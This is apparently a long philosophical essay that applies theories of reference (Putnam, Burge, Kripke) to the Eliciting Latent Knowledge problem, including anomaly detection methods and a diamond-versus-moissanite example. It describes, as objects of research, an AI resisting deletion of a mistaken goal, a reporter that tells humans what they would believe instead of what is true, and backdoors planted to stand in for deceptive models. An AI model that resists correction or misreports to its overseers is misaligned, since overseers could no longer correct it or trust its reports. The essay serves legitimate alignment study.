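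The man responds to the doctor by accepting that he was wrong about arthritis, rather than by saying that he had a private concept which covered thighs. His response makes sense only if his thought was already about the condition that doctors call arthritis. The same argument works for things with no hidden structure to discover. Someone who thinks that a contract must be in writing has a false belief about contracts, which lawyers can correct.

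### The same-kind rule

For words like "water", "gold" and "diamond", Putnam's account comes down to a rule:

*A kind term applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of most of the samples that anchored its use.*

The samples are the things people were in contact with when they introduced the word for them or applied it to them. The underlying nature is whatever explains the samples' observable properties, such as the arrangement of carbon atoms that makes diamonds hard. The word applies to something if and only if it has the underlying nature that most of the samples share.

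The rule includes the word "most" because people make mistakes. If a dealer sells some glass as diamond, or a teacher points at some gin and says "water", that doesn't make "diamond" apply to glass or "water" apply to gin.

Early versions of the theory held that only the first naming determines what a word refers to, which makes it hard to explain how the referent could ever change. Raatikainen discusses a case in which aliens secretly replace all the water on Earth with XYZ. A century later, it seems, "water" might well refer to XYZ. Michael Devitt proposes that every later use in direct contact with the stuff anchors the word again, so new samples gradually outweigh old ones. This seems right, but it leaves open how quickly old samples lose their weight, and for some time after the switch there may be no definite answer to what "water" refers to.

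Under this rule, a whole community can be wrong about what it is talking about. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that passed every ancient Greek test for gold but that a modern laboratory could easily tell from gold. Every Greek would have called it gold, and Putnam thinks they would all have been wrong. If Archimedes had seen the metal separate into two others when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, even without learning any modern theory. Raatikainen adds that Archimedes actually asked whether something could pass the usual tests and still not be gold. That question would have made no sense if "gold" had meant "whatever passes the usual tests".

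The mistake could be much bigger than this. Putnam thinks that if we discovered that all cats had always been robots controlled from Mars, we would say that cats had turned out to be robots, not that there had never been any cats. The philosopher Jerrold Katz disagreed, and how ordinary speakers react to such stories is an empirical question. If Putnam is right, even a belief as basic as "cats are animals" doesn't determine what the word "cat" refers to.

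Putnam thinks the rule covers most nouns, including words for artefacts such as "pencil". He makes an exception for words like "hunter", which just means someone who hunts.

### A standard for an AI's answers

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault asks whether the thing on the pedestal is a diamond. The rule becomes a standard for the reporter's answer in three steps:

1. Identify the samples that anchored the owner's word "diamond". These include stones that other people handled long before the owner learned the word.
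2. Find the underlying nature that most of them share, using the best knowledge available, including the AI's.
3. Count "yes" as correct if the thing on the pedestal has that nature, and "no" as correct if it doesn't.

When a question is about one particular stone, the chain leading back to that stone, rather than a set of samples, determines what the concept refers to. For words like "arthritis" and "contract", the practice of the owner's community determines what the word covers.

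The owner's beliefs about diamonds don't appear in the second or third step. They can help show which samples matter, but the owner may be wrong about what the samples have in common. Putnam considers the objection that nobody is in a position to say that Archimedes was wrong about the metal. He replies that we are, using the best theory we have. By the same reasoning, an AI with a better theory than ours would be in a position to correct us, so every living person might reject a correct answer.

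This standard requires facts about history that the predictor may not need for its predictions. A model that forecasts camera footage perfectly could represent the object on the pedestal completely without representing the stones that people called "diamonds" three hundred years ago. Someone would have to supply that information, or at least representative samples of those stones.

### The internalist case

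Internalists think a word's meaning depends only on what is in the speaker's head. Raatikainen considers their usual replies to Putnam and rejects them all, though some of his arguments are better than others.

The most popular reply is that in 1750 the word "water" applied to both liquids. Raatikainen objects that an externalist needs only one possible case in which everything seems the same to two speakers who are talking about different things. He says that denying this possibility means claiming that substances can't differ without some observable difference. That doesn't follow, because an internalist can accept that H₂O and XYZ are different substances and say that one word covered both, just as "metal" covers iron and tin. Raatikainen's other, stronger objection is that if the word once covered both liquids, its meaning changed when chemists analysed water, and it is hard to say what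 they had discovered the composition of.

Another reply is that Putnam doesn't fully understand the word "elm". Raatikainen grants that this may be true but thinks it is irrelevant, since someone who asks "What do the leaves of elms look like?" is plainly asking about elms.

Some internalists try to make the chain of use part of the speaker's thought, so that "Aristotle" means something like "the person at the other end of the chain that leads to my use of this name". Raatikainen answers that Oscar and his counterpart would then have thoughts about two different people, so the thoughts wouldn't be purely internal. An internalist could reply that the two men have the same rule in their heads and only the result of applying it differs. The disagreement would then hardly matter for judging an AI's answers, because both sides would agree that the referent depends on the speaker's surroundings.

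The linguist Noam Chomsky objects more radically. He doubts that words refer to things in the world at all, because people use them too flexibly. If you fill a cup from the tap and dip a tea bag into it, the cup now contains tea, not water. Suppose the waterworks then puts tea into the reservoir as a purifier, and you fill a second cup from the tap. Chomsky says that the second cup contains water, even if no chemist could tell its contents from those of the first. If so, the underlying nature of the liquid doesn't settle whether it is water.

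It is even harder to say what "London" refers to. People can say that London is unhappy, ugly and polluted, and that it should be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away. In one sentence, they treat it as a population, a set of buildings, a body of air and something that could survive the loss of its site. It is hard to think of a single object that could be all of these. Chomsky concludes that a word's meaning gives people various ways of thinking and talking about the world, and that it is people, rather than words, who refer to things.

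Vogel (2016), in *Lexical Flexibility, Natural Language, and Ontology*, uses this to argue against the claim that the meaning of any expression in a language determines the conditions under which it is true. Vogel argues that an externalist who keeps this claim must either believe in some very odd objects or give up good explanations of how people use words. Vogel also follows Chomsky in treating a language as part of the human mind. Children speak their language competently by the age of four, and nobody could explain how they get to know it if it were an abstract object that paired infinitely many expressions with meanings. This view of language threatens Burge's argument in particular, which seems to depend on a shared language that an individual speaker can get wrong.

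This flexibility rules out any simple scheme that looks up a word and returns its referent, but the externalist standard doesn't need one. Vogel is concerned with the part of a word's meaning that stays the same across uses, whereas a reporter has to answer a question that a particular person asked on a particular occasion. Chomsky accepts that people refer to things when they speak, and what they refer to could still depend on their surroundings.

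Putnam says that two liquids are the same if they agree in their important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" may mean chemically pure water in one conversation and whatever is in Lake Michigan in another. This doesn't fully cover the tea example, where the liquid's origin matters more than its composition. But whether a liquid came straight from the tap is also a fact about the world, and people can be wrong about it.

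Vogel's classification of views about language includes one on which a language is in the mind but the meanings of its words are relations to things outside the mind. Vogel says the arguments show only that philosophers shouldn't take externalism for granted, not that it is false. According to Raatikainen, externalists need only claim that what some words refer to depends partly on things outside the mind.

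Externalists still have to concede that if interests determine which kind of sameness matters, a reporter can't find the referent from samples alone. It also needs information about what the person was asking for, and much of that is in the person's head.

### From philosophy to AI

An idea much like externalism appeared early in writing on AI safety. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argues that an AI should treat the goals its programmers give it as uncertain hypotheses about something outside itself, not as correct by definition. The programmers were trying to describe that thing and may have described it badly. Yudkowsky calls this approach external reference semantics.

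The purpose is to let people correct the AI. Suppose it has the goals G₁, G₂ and G₃, and the programmers realise that G₃ was a mistake. If the AI takes all three to be correct by definition, it will resist losing G₃, because it will predict that keeping G₃ fulfils three of its goals and deleting it fulfils only two. If the AI instead regards G₃ as a guess about what it should be doing, the programmers' wish to delete G₃ is evidence that the guess was wrong.

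Yudkowsky gives an example in which an AI thinks some action is probably friendly, which roughly means good for people. The action is friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. In 72,000 of these the programmer says it is friendly, in 17,991 the programmer says nothing, and in 9 the programmer mistakenly calls it unfriendly. If the programmer would also call it unfriendly in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where it is unfriendly, then hearing the programmer say so lowers the AI's probability that the action is friendly from 90% to 9/9,009, or about one in a thousand.

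Yudkowsky warns that using probabilities isn't enough. If an AI merely raises or lowers a number whenever a programmer types a certain sentence, the typed sentence is its real goal, and "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." A reporter can fail in the same way by treating matching human labels as the whole task, as the human simulator does, instead of using the labels as evidence about the diamond.

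This is only half of an externalist theory. The AI gets its concept of friendliness from programmers it believes know about the referent, much as a speaker gets a name from an earlier speaker, but that doesn't explain what makes the programmers' own word "friendliness" refer to anything.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever (2021) later applied externalism to the internal states and outputs of AI systems. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases in which human assessors had scored people's credit. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness.

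You can tell what some programs' output means by reading their code. A short program can test whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller whole number above 1, and anyone who reads the program can see why its output means that the number is prime. SmartCredit has about 150,000 connections between its artificial neurons, and nobody can tell what its outputs mean by examining those connections. Cappelen and Dever think that trying to do so is a mistake, like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They argue that an AI's states mean what they do at least partly because of its relations to its environment and to the people who made and use it. Their account of SmartCredit starts from the idea that its causal history makes its outputs about credit risk.

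They don't think existing externalist theories are ready for this job, because these theories assume too much about human beings. They also don't claim to have refuted the sceptic who says that talk of what an AI "says" is only a figure of speech. In ELK, their proposal applies to the AI's side of the translation. If they are right, working out what a variable in the predictor stands for requires knowing what it has been connected to, as well as how it affects other variables. But SmartCredit's history includes both people's creditworthiness and the assessors' opinions of it, so a theory that appeals to history must explain why the score is about one and not the other.

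### Can history fix a referent on its own?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) consider the objection that a model trained only on text can't refer to anything, because it has never been in contact with the things the text is about. They reply that the text is more than bare symbols, because people wrote it using words whose histories lead back to things in the world.

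Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace it in the sand would say nothing. Luke has no experience of Peano and almost no true beliefs about him, so neither experience nor true beliefs can explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They think a language model might belong to such a community too, but they don't claim to have proved it.

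Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't determine its referent on its own, even for humans. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O should cite something true of H₂O and false of the alternatives. The word's history rules out XYZ, which played no part in how people on Earth came to use the word. But it doesn't rule out oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen, so any causal chain that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen.

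Ostertag tries to repair the account by suggesting that "water" may refer to H₂O because chemists use the word only when they have a pure sample of H₂O in front of them. But chemists also use it when they ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. Counting only their scientific conversations would mean that ordinary speakers somehow defer to chemists in those conversations but not in others. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants a warm water bath and one who is running an experiment sensitive to isotopes will accept different things as water.

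Ostertag's argument works against a theory that relies on history alone, but it doesn't refute Kripke or Putnam, who also rely on what speakers intend. Someone who teaches the word "water" by pointing means "the same liquid as this", which rules out oxygen because it isn't a liquid at room temperature. Raatikainen describes a more general solution by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which people introduce a word with a range of samples, a range of things that are not samples, and some properties that the samples share. They guess that one underlying feature helps to cause all these properties. Air contains oxygen and nobody calls it water, so oxygen alone can't be that feature.

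Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but they think it would have to be very undemanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference. It might be no more than an implicit aim to use words as one's community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this isn't enough. A woman sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her word referred to the animal. Both uses of "bat" have good histories in her community, so her word's reference must depend on her intention on that occasion, not just on a general aim to speak as the community does.

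Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models' outputs have no meaning, because the models lack such intentions. The externalist standard doesn't depend on whether they are right, because it applies to the words of the human who asks the question, and humans do have intentions. But Ostertag's argument and the bat example also apply to human words, so the same-kind rule has to include the speaker's intentions. Those intentions determine which samples are relevant and what kind of sameness matters, and the world then determines which things are the same as the samples in that way.

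## Which standard does the ELK problem itself assume?

Christiano and colleagues use both standards in their account of ELK without choosing between them. They describe the reporter they want in terms of the human's model, but their informal test for whether an AI knows something starts from facts about the world.

The direct translator fills in the nodes of the human's Bayes net, so it uses D to answer the guard's question about the diamond, as the latent-variable standard requires.

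In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe the translation differently. They suppose that each Bayes net predicts well because of some real correspondence between it and the world. The translator should combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net. On this description, D takes its value from the vault, and the predictor's variables matter only as evidence about the vault. The footnote doesn't explain what either correspondence consists of.

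### The test for knowledge

A solution to ELK must produce a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list seven features that would together make a convincing case that a solution has failed. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and rigged the camera to show a false image. The guard asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter answers "no". In the table, a criterion is referential if it concerns the thing the guard is asking about.

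| Criterion | In the SmartVault | Referential? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question is clearly about something "out there", Z, both on this occasion and in the relevant training examples | Z is the tampering | Yes |
| 2. The two possible answers are very different | "No" and "yes" | No, it compares answers |
| 3. Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them | A rigged camera can show a diamond that has gone | Partly: the effects are in the world, but the understanding is the human's |
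| 4. The AI understands how the human uses the relevant words, even about hypothetical cases, and answers correctly when the human can tell what happened | The AI can predict what the guard would call "tampering" | Mostly no, it concerns the human's language |
| 5. Z matters to the AI's training task, so different outputs would have been best if Z had been different | Without tampering, the best forecast would have been an empty pedestal | Yes |
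| 6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and the AI does better at its task because of that correlation | A variable that tracks tampering improves the forecasts | Yes |
| 7. On this occasion, the same feature makes the AI's output fit the real world much better than it would fit a world where the reporter's answer was right | The AI forecasts a diamond on the screen, which would be wrong if the camera were sound | Yes |

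The sixth criterion is close to an externalist theory of the AI's own states. Under this criterion, the predictor counts as knowing about the tampering partly because the tampering is causally linked to the predictor's success. Cappelen and Dever similarly use SmartCredit's causal history to explain what its scores are about.

The seventh criterion works less well if the guard asks about the diamond instead of the camera. When the false image is perfect, a forecast that the screen will show a diamond is equally accurate whether or not the diamond was stolen. Christiano and colleagues can allow for this because they don't treat the criteria as necessary for knowledge. Still, it suggests that a predictor might have a much better reason to represent the tampering than the theft.

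Starting from Z doesn't make the test externalist about the guard's words. The first criterion assumes that the question is about Z but leaves open what makes it about Z. The clues in the third and fourth concern what the guard knows about Z's effects and how the guard would use the word. Someone who holds the latent-variable view could accept all of this. Putnam would add the word's history, and would expect people to misjudge hypothetical cases whenever they didn't know the underlying nature of the thing. The list does rule out the idea that the question is only about the guard's own estimate.

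### Why the human's inference can't be the standard

Before writing the report, Christiano had put the problem into symbols. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano, uses the same set-up. The human's world model has four parts:

W = (S, P, Ω, O)

S is the set of possible courses of events, as the human thinks of them, and P gives their probabilities before the human has seen anything. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos. O is the observation function, which gives the observation that each course of events would produce. If an idealised human sees ω and someone asks the question q, the human's answer is

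HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The human works out how probable each course of events s is, given the observation, and the function Answer turns these probabilities into words. The AI has a model of the same form, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which shares only the observations with the human's. If c translates the AI's courses of events into the human's, the intended answer is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

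It might seem natural to say that the right value for a human variable is whatever this idealised human would infer. But that amounts to replacing c with another translation:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

To apply c\*, the AI starts from what it believes happened, works out what the camera would show, and predicts what a human would conclude from that, which is exactly what the human simulator does.

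In one of the AI's states, the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera is working properly. In another, the diamond is gone and the camera is showing a false image. The screen shows a diamond in both, so c\* translates them identically, and with the guard's numbers it gives odds of 9,900 to 1 that the diamond is there. A cleverer guard wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect reasoning from the picture. More cameras would add information to ω, but c\* still couldn't distinguish states that looked the same on all of them.

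If "correct" meant "what the human would infer", there would be no latent knowledge left to elicit. The latent-variable standard therefore has to give D a true value that can differ from even the guard's best inference. Christiano and colleagues draw this distinction when they say that the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe and the human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe.

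*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* represents the distinction with two functions: λ gives the features that a course of events really has, and ε gives the features that a person believes are present after making an observation. The two can differ even if the person sees everything, since someone can read every line of an attempted proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. If developers know ε, they can interpret feedback as a judgement of what the person thought had happened. In one early experiment, evaluators praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but their praise is still good evidence that they value grasping.

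### What could pick out the right translation?

Christiano's set-up assumes that a suitable c exists without defining it. One could require that translating and then predicting give the same result as predicting and then translating, which is the second part of the mismatch score from the discussion of de Blanc and Kosoy. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a useless translation, which sends every state of the AI's model to an empty board, passes this test perfectly because an empty board stays empty. The other part of the score, which compares observations, would rule that translation out, but harder cases remain.

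In one of these, a human watches an enormous Game of Life board but sees only how many live cells each large block contains. The human sorts blocks into still life, which never changes, and soup, which keeps churning. The human has protected something with thick walls of still life, and an adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts so that the wall looks the same. The human would infer that this part is still life, but *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* concludes that the AI should call it soup.

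It isn't obvious that a role-preserving translation would do so. Ordinary soup grows, shrinks or disappears, so "still life" predicts the cell counts better as long as nothing tries to get through the wall. One reason to prefer "soup" is that an intruder can get through the wall, and in the human's model intruders can get through soup but not still life. Another is that the cells underneath really are changing. The latent-variable standard can use the first reason, and an externalist would probably find the second sufficient.

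Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). One proposal tried to pick out the honest reporter by requiring its answers to change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up too fast for the camera to record. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly reports that all is well, while the direct translator gives nearly the same answer throughout.

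But Alignment Research Center staff found a counterexample. A predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences, and adding "not" to one of them would barely alter the predictor's state while greatly changing what it represents. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply in response to a tiny change in state. Smooth changes in the world needn't correspond to smooth changes in the model, so smoothness can't define the right translation without a prior account of what the model's states represent.

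### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the problem to what they call narrow elicitation. The reporter has to answer only questions that already mean something to the human, and only where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. It doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle disputes about definitions. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it has clearly committed robbery, but it is much less clear whether replacing the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one at a time over many years, counts as robbery. In that second case, the reporter may answer either way.

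It is enough that a person who knew where the diamond had ended up would be sure how to answer, even if the guard can't follow the theft.

They think this might be all that safety requires. An AI that kept people safe and gave them time to become wiser could leave the hard questions to their future selves. If it became unclear whether people were alive or healthy, something would already have gone badly wrong.

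On their account, we mainly need to learn why people look safe. Normally they look safe because they are living ordinary lives in front of working cameras. But they could also look safe because the camera is pointing at a video, because actors have taken their place, or because tiny computers control their neurons. The reporter must distinguish the normal case from all of these. It doesn't have to describe what happened in an abnormal case, and may even report that something happened by chance, as long as it doesn't report that the normal thing happened.

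How much detail this requires depends on the human's model. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain make him say "7". Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better account of why anyone picks 7. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to report that he learned it at school. People do have a model of how someone remembers a fact, and it gives a false account of Bob's answer.

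### The chair and the strawberry

Two of the examples apply this approach to objects. In one, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields, and someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI's model may contain nothing that persists from one minute to the next. The AI should still answer "yes", because the human's model explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by treating it as the same chair.

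Now suppose someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05. The second chair looks the same because somebody chose it to match, so it would be wrong to say that the first one has been there all along. If the person had instead replaced the chair a tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but it would still be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

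In the other example, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to settle whether the object is one. They want to be able to keep asking why it is there. A normal strawberry is there because someone picked it from a plant, and the plant grew from a seed that came from another strawberry plant. Eventually the explanation reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant. The object on the plate has no such history, so the reporter's explanation would have to be something like "the atoms happened to come together" or "something you don't understand happened."

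These examples are externalist in one respect. Questions about two indistinguishable chairs have different answers because the chairs have different origins, and the explanation of the strawberry ends with ordinary plants of the kind that fixed the word's reference. But the examples depend on the object's history, while Kripke and Putnam are mainly concerned with the word's. This difference matters little for a question about one particular chair, because "this chair", like the owner's phrase "the diamond", works much like a name.

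The choice of standard matters more for a kind of thing. Under Putnam's same-kind rule, a manufactured strawberry is a strawberry if it shares the underlying nature of ordinary ones, unless descent from other strawberries is part of that nature. The rule therefore answers, at least in principle, the question that Christiano and colleagues set aside. Their own approach also relies on the human's model, which supplies the expected story by specifying which histories are normal and which facts need explaining, but the world determines whether that story is true. Their brief remarks about an AI that knows about viruses, while people believe in miasma, combine the human's model and the world in the same way.

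### Defining a thing by the reason for its effects

ARC later tried to turn the question "Why does it look like that?" into a method. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes it in outline:

1. Collect training cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find the normal reason for this, meaning an explanation of how the predictor comes to forecast such a specific pattern, with several cameras showing consistent views of an object that doesn't change.
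3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation applies.

For a predictor that models physics in detail, the explanation for the diamond appearing on camera might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, that explanation no longer applies. The arrangement of atoms wasn't stable, and the image looks the same only because the thief built the fake to match. The explanation wouldn't apply even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. If a thief's actions somehow left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, ARC suggests defining them as "not stealing the diamond".

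This has the same structure as Putnam's rule. The training cases are the samples, and the target is whatever explains what they have in common, even if no human could describe it. But the explanation is about the predictor's computation, so it picks out the real diamond only if the predictor models the diamond well.

The method also needs a way to decide which reasons are normal, since the training set may include a few cases of tampering. ARC picks a small number ε larger than the total share of training cases that bad reasons account for. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases might then be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set explains it.

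For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody comes (90% of cases), because the vault stops a thief (9.99%), or because of tampering (0.01%), and that ε is 0.1%. A set can leave out tampering but must include the other two, so the method flags tampering and accepts a successful defence. If thieves had almost never come during training, so that successful defences also made up only 0.01% of cases, a set could leave out both defence and tampering and still account for 99.98%. The method would then flag a successful new defence just as it flags a hacked camera.

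The Game of Life shows the same difficulty more simply. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally. Alignment Research Center researchers propose a test on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with two sensors 50 cells apart both horizontally and vertically, so a glider takes 200 steps to travel between them. In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has triggered both. The method should distinguish these cases from ones in which two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

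Observers who see only the sensor readings might use "glider" for whatever travels from one sensor to the other. They are in the same position as people who used the word "water" in 1750, and they would learn from a good explanation of the readings that gliders are five-cell patterns. But the full explanation also includes the fact that gliders usually form by chance from the starting arrangement. Some patterns, known as glider guns, produce one glider after another. If the method required gliders to fit the full explanation, it would exclude the ones made by guns, though the observers surely meant to include them.

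ARC suggests using two sensors to locate the target. In the vault, these could be the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody comes or a new defence stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. The diamond's safety is the first common cause found by tracing the two readings backwards. A thief who fakes both readings bypasses that cause but is also a common cause of them, so the method must use the training cases to work out which common cause normally links the readings.

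With only one sensor, nothing would distinguish the diamond's safety from earlier causes in the same chain. SmartCredit's score raised a similar problem. Using a second sensor is a promising way to narrow down the referent, but as of 2022, ARC had largely put the idea on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

### Where the work stands

ARC has since concentrated on that earlier step. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to explain mechanistically how neural networks behave in training, predict from this how they will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train them better. He still believes that explanations would make it possible to define targets by the causes of regularities. He adds in a footnote that ARC hasn't spent much time on such definitions recently, because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all.

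The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the hoped-for process in more detail. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. According to FAR.AI's page for the talk *Low probability estimation*, the guiding conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, then a method that analyses the model's structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC has been testing this on simple networks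 with random weights, which have no concepts, including that of a diamond.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a researcher who had left ARC sceptical of its plans, raises a problem that bears on the choice of standard. Some facts about a model have no deeper explanation inside it. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. If researchers may accept some regularities as brute facts, they might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as one, and so miss deception.

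Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything purely computational and to learn only facts about the data from outside. An explanation of why an AI does well at a task may therefore include facts about its environment, such as that the calculator it uses is accurate. If so, the reason a predictor forecasts a diamond lies partly in the vault and partly in the network, as an externalist would expect. Christiano thinks this part of the plan can work but says it has received less attention than the rest.

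Other researchers have continued to work on detecting abnormal mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests detectors on language models with modified "quirky" datasets, and concludes that the methods may be adequate for low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for more. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers use backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, because they can't easily obtain models that reason deceptively. It detects anomalies with influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affect an output, rather than with a model's internal activations, which an adversary can disguise.

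Researchers who plant a backdoor trigger decide in advance what counts as abnormal, so backdoor tests can show whether a method separates two mechanisms but not whether it has found the mechanism people mean by a word.

### Can ELK ignore the border cases?

Christiano and colleagues could reply that none of this needs settling yet, because the failures they study are blatant. They expect the field to have made a great deal of progress by the time anyone has to argue about whether the AI "really knew". This is a convincing argument about what to work on first.

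It is less convincing as a claim about what a finished reporter needs. If the reporter may give any answer in a border case, some of those answers will be "yes, everything is fine", and the SmartVault's search for highly rated plans will favour plans that lead to those answers. Christiano and colleagues say that ambiguity about whether people are healthy is already a sign of trouble, but people can act on it only if the reporter tells them that the case is ambiguous. To do that, the reporter needs some way of recognising where the clear cases end.

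Asking why things look as they do solves part of this problem. The reporter doesn't have to classify the manufactured strawberry as real or fake if it can report that the object has an abnormal history. But a clever new defence of the diamond also has an abnormal history, and people would want the AI to use it. To approve the defence and reject the hacked camera, the reporter has to distinguish the abnormal histories that leave the diamond safe from those that don't, and that depends on what "the diamond is safe" refers to.

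It also isn't obvious which cases are clear. Suppose a machine arranges carbon atoms into the crystal structure of diamond, and someone asks whether the result is a diamond. Under Putnam's rule, the answer is clearly yes, because the object has the same underlying nature as the stones that fixed the word's reference. It could be a borderline case for someone whose model of diamonds includes their coming out of the ground.

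## When do the two standards give different correct answers?

The two standards disagree only mildly about the manufactured diamond, if they disagree at all. Asking "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" about several objects shows how much the two standards can differ.

The question has to be about "a diamond", because "the diamond" works like a name and no replacement would count as the diamond. Suppose the owner has just bought a stone and a courier has put it on the pedestal. Unless a thief gets in, nothing odd happens in the vault, and the only doubt is what kind of stone the courier brought.

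### Four cases

| What is really there | Human simulator | Latent-variable standard | Externalist standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mined diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing; a thief has taken the stone and the camera shows a false image | Yes | No | No |
| A diamond grown in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A moissanite that passes every test the owner knows | Yes | Yes | No |

The human simulator always answers "yes" because the footage always looks the same. That answer is wrong under both standards in the second row, since anyone who walked up to the pedestal would find it empty.

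The two standards give different answers in the last row. Moissanite is silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as a substitute for diamond. Better footage wouldn't help the human simulator here, because even if the owner went into the vault and ran every test they knew, they would still conclude that the stone was a diamond.

Something close to this has happened. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) grades diamonds and engraves some of them with a report number. GIA (2020) describes a 1.02-carat moissanite that arrived at its Johannesburg laboratory with a forged engraving. The number belonged to a natural diamond of the same weight. The laboratory easily caught the forgery, but a buyer who looked up the number would have found a genuine report with a matching weight.

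### How well moissanite fits the role

Under the latent-variable standard, whether "yes" is correct in the last row depends on what the owner's model contains. Suppose the model has a variable for whether an object is a diamond and links that variable to three tests. One test uses a thermal probe, a hand-held instrument that checks how well a stone conducts heat. The probabilities in this example are invented.

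| Test | Chance of passing if it is a diamond | Chance of passing if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Scratches glass | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Passes a thermal probe | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Sparkles | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The mismatch score M(φ) can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure of distance, as de Blanc did. This is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible results of a test, where p is the AI's probability and q the owner's. If the AI knows how each test would come out, it gives the actual result a probability of 1, and the sum reduces to −ln q for that result. The best translation is then the one that makes the actual results most probable.

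For a stone that passes all three tests, the logarithms of those probabilities are:

ln P(results | diamond) = ln(0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ −0.11

ln P(results | not diamond) = ln(0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3) ≈ −6.73

A score closer to zero means a better fit. The results are about 745 times more probable if the stone is a diamond, so the latent-variable standard counts a moissanite that passes all three tests as a diamond. This holds whether or not anyone runs the tests, because the score covers every action in the owner's model.

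Not every imitation meets the standard. Cubic zirconia, the most popular one, scratches glass and sparkles, but Lang Antiques' *Cubic Zirconia* notes that it insulates against heat, so it fails a thermal probe test. It scores ln(0.95 × 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ −4.71 as a diamond and ln(0.2 × 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ −2.83 as something else. An empty pedestal, if it counts as failing all three tests, scores −10.60 as a diamond and −0.60 as something else.

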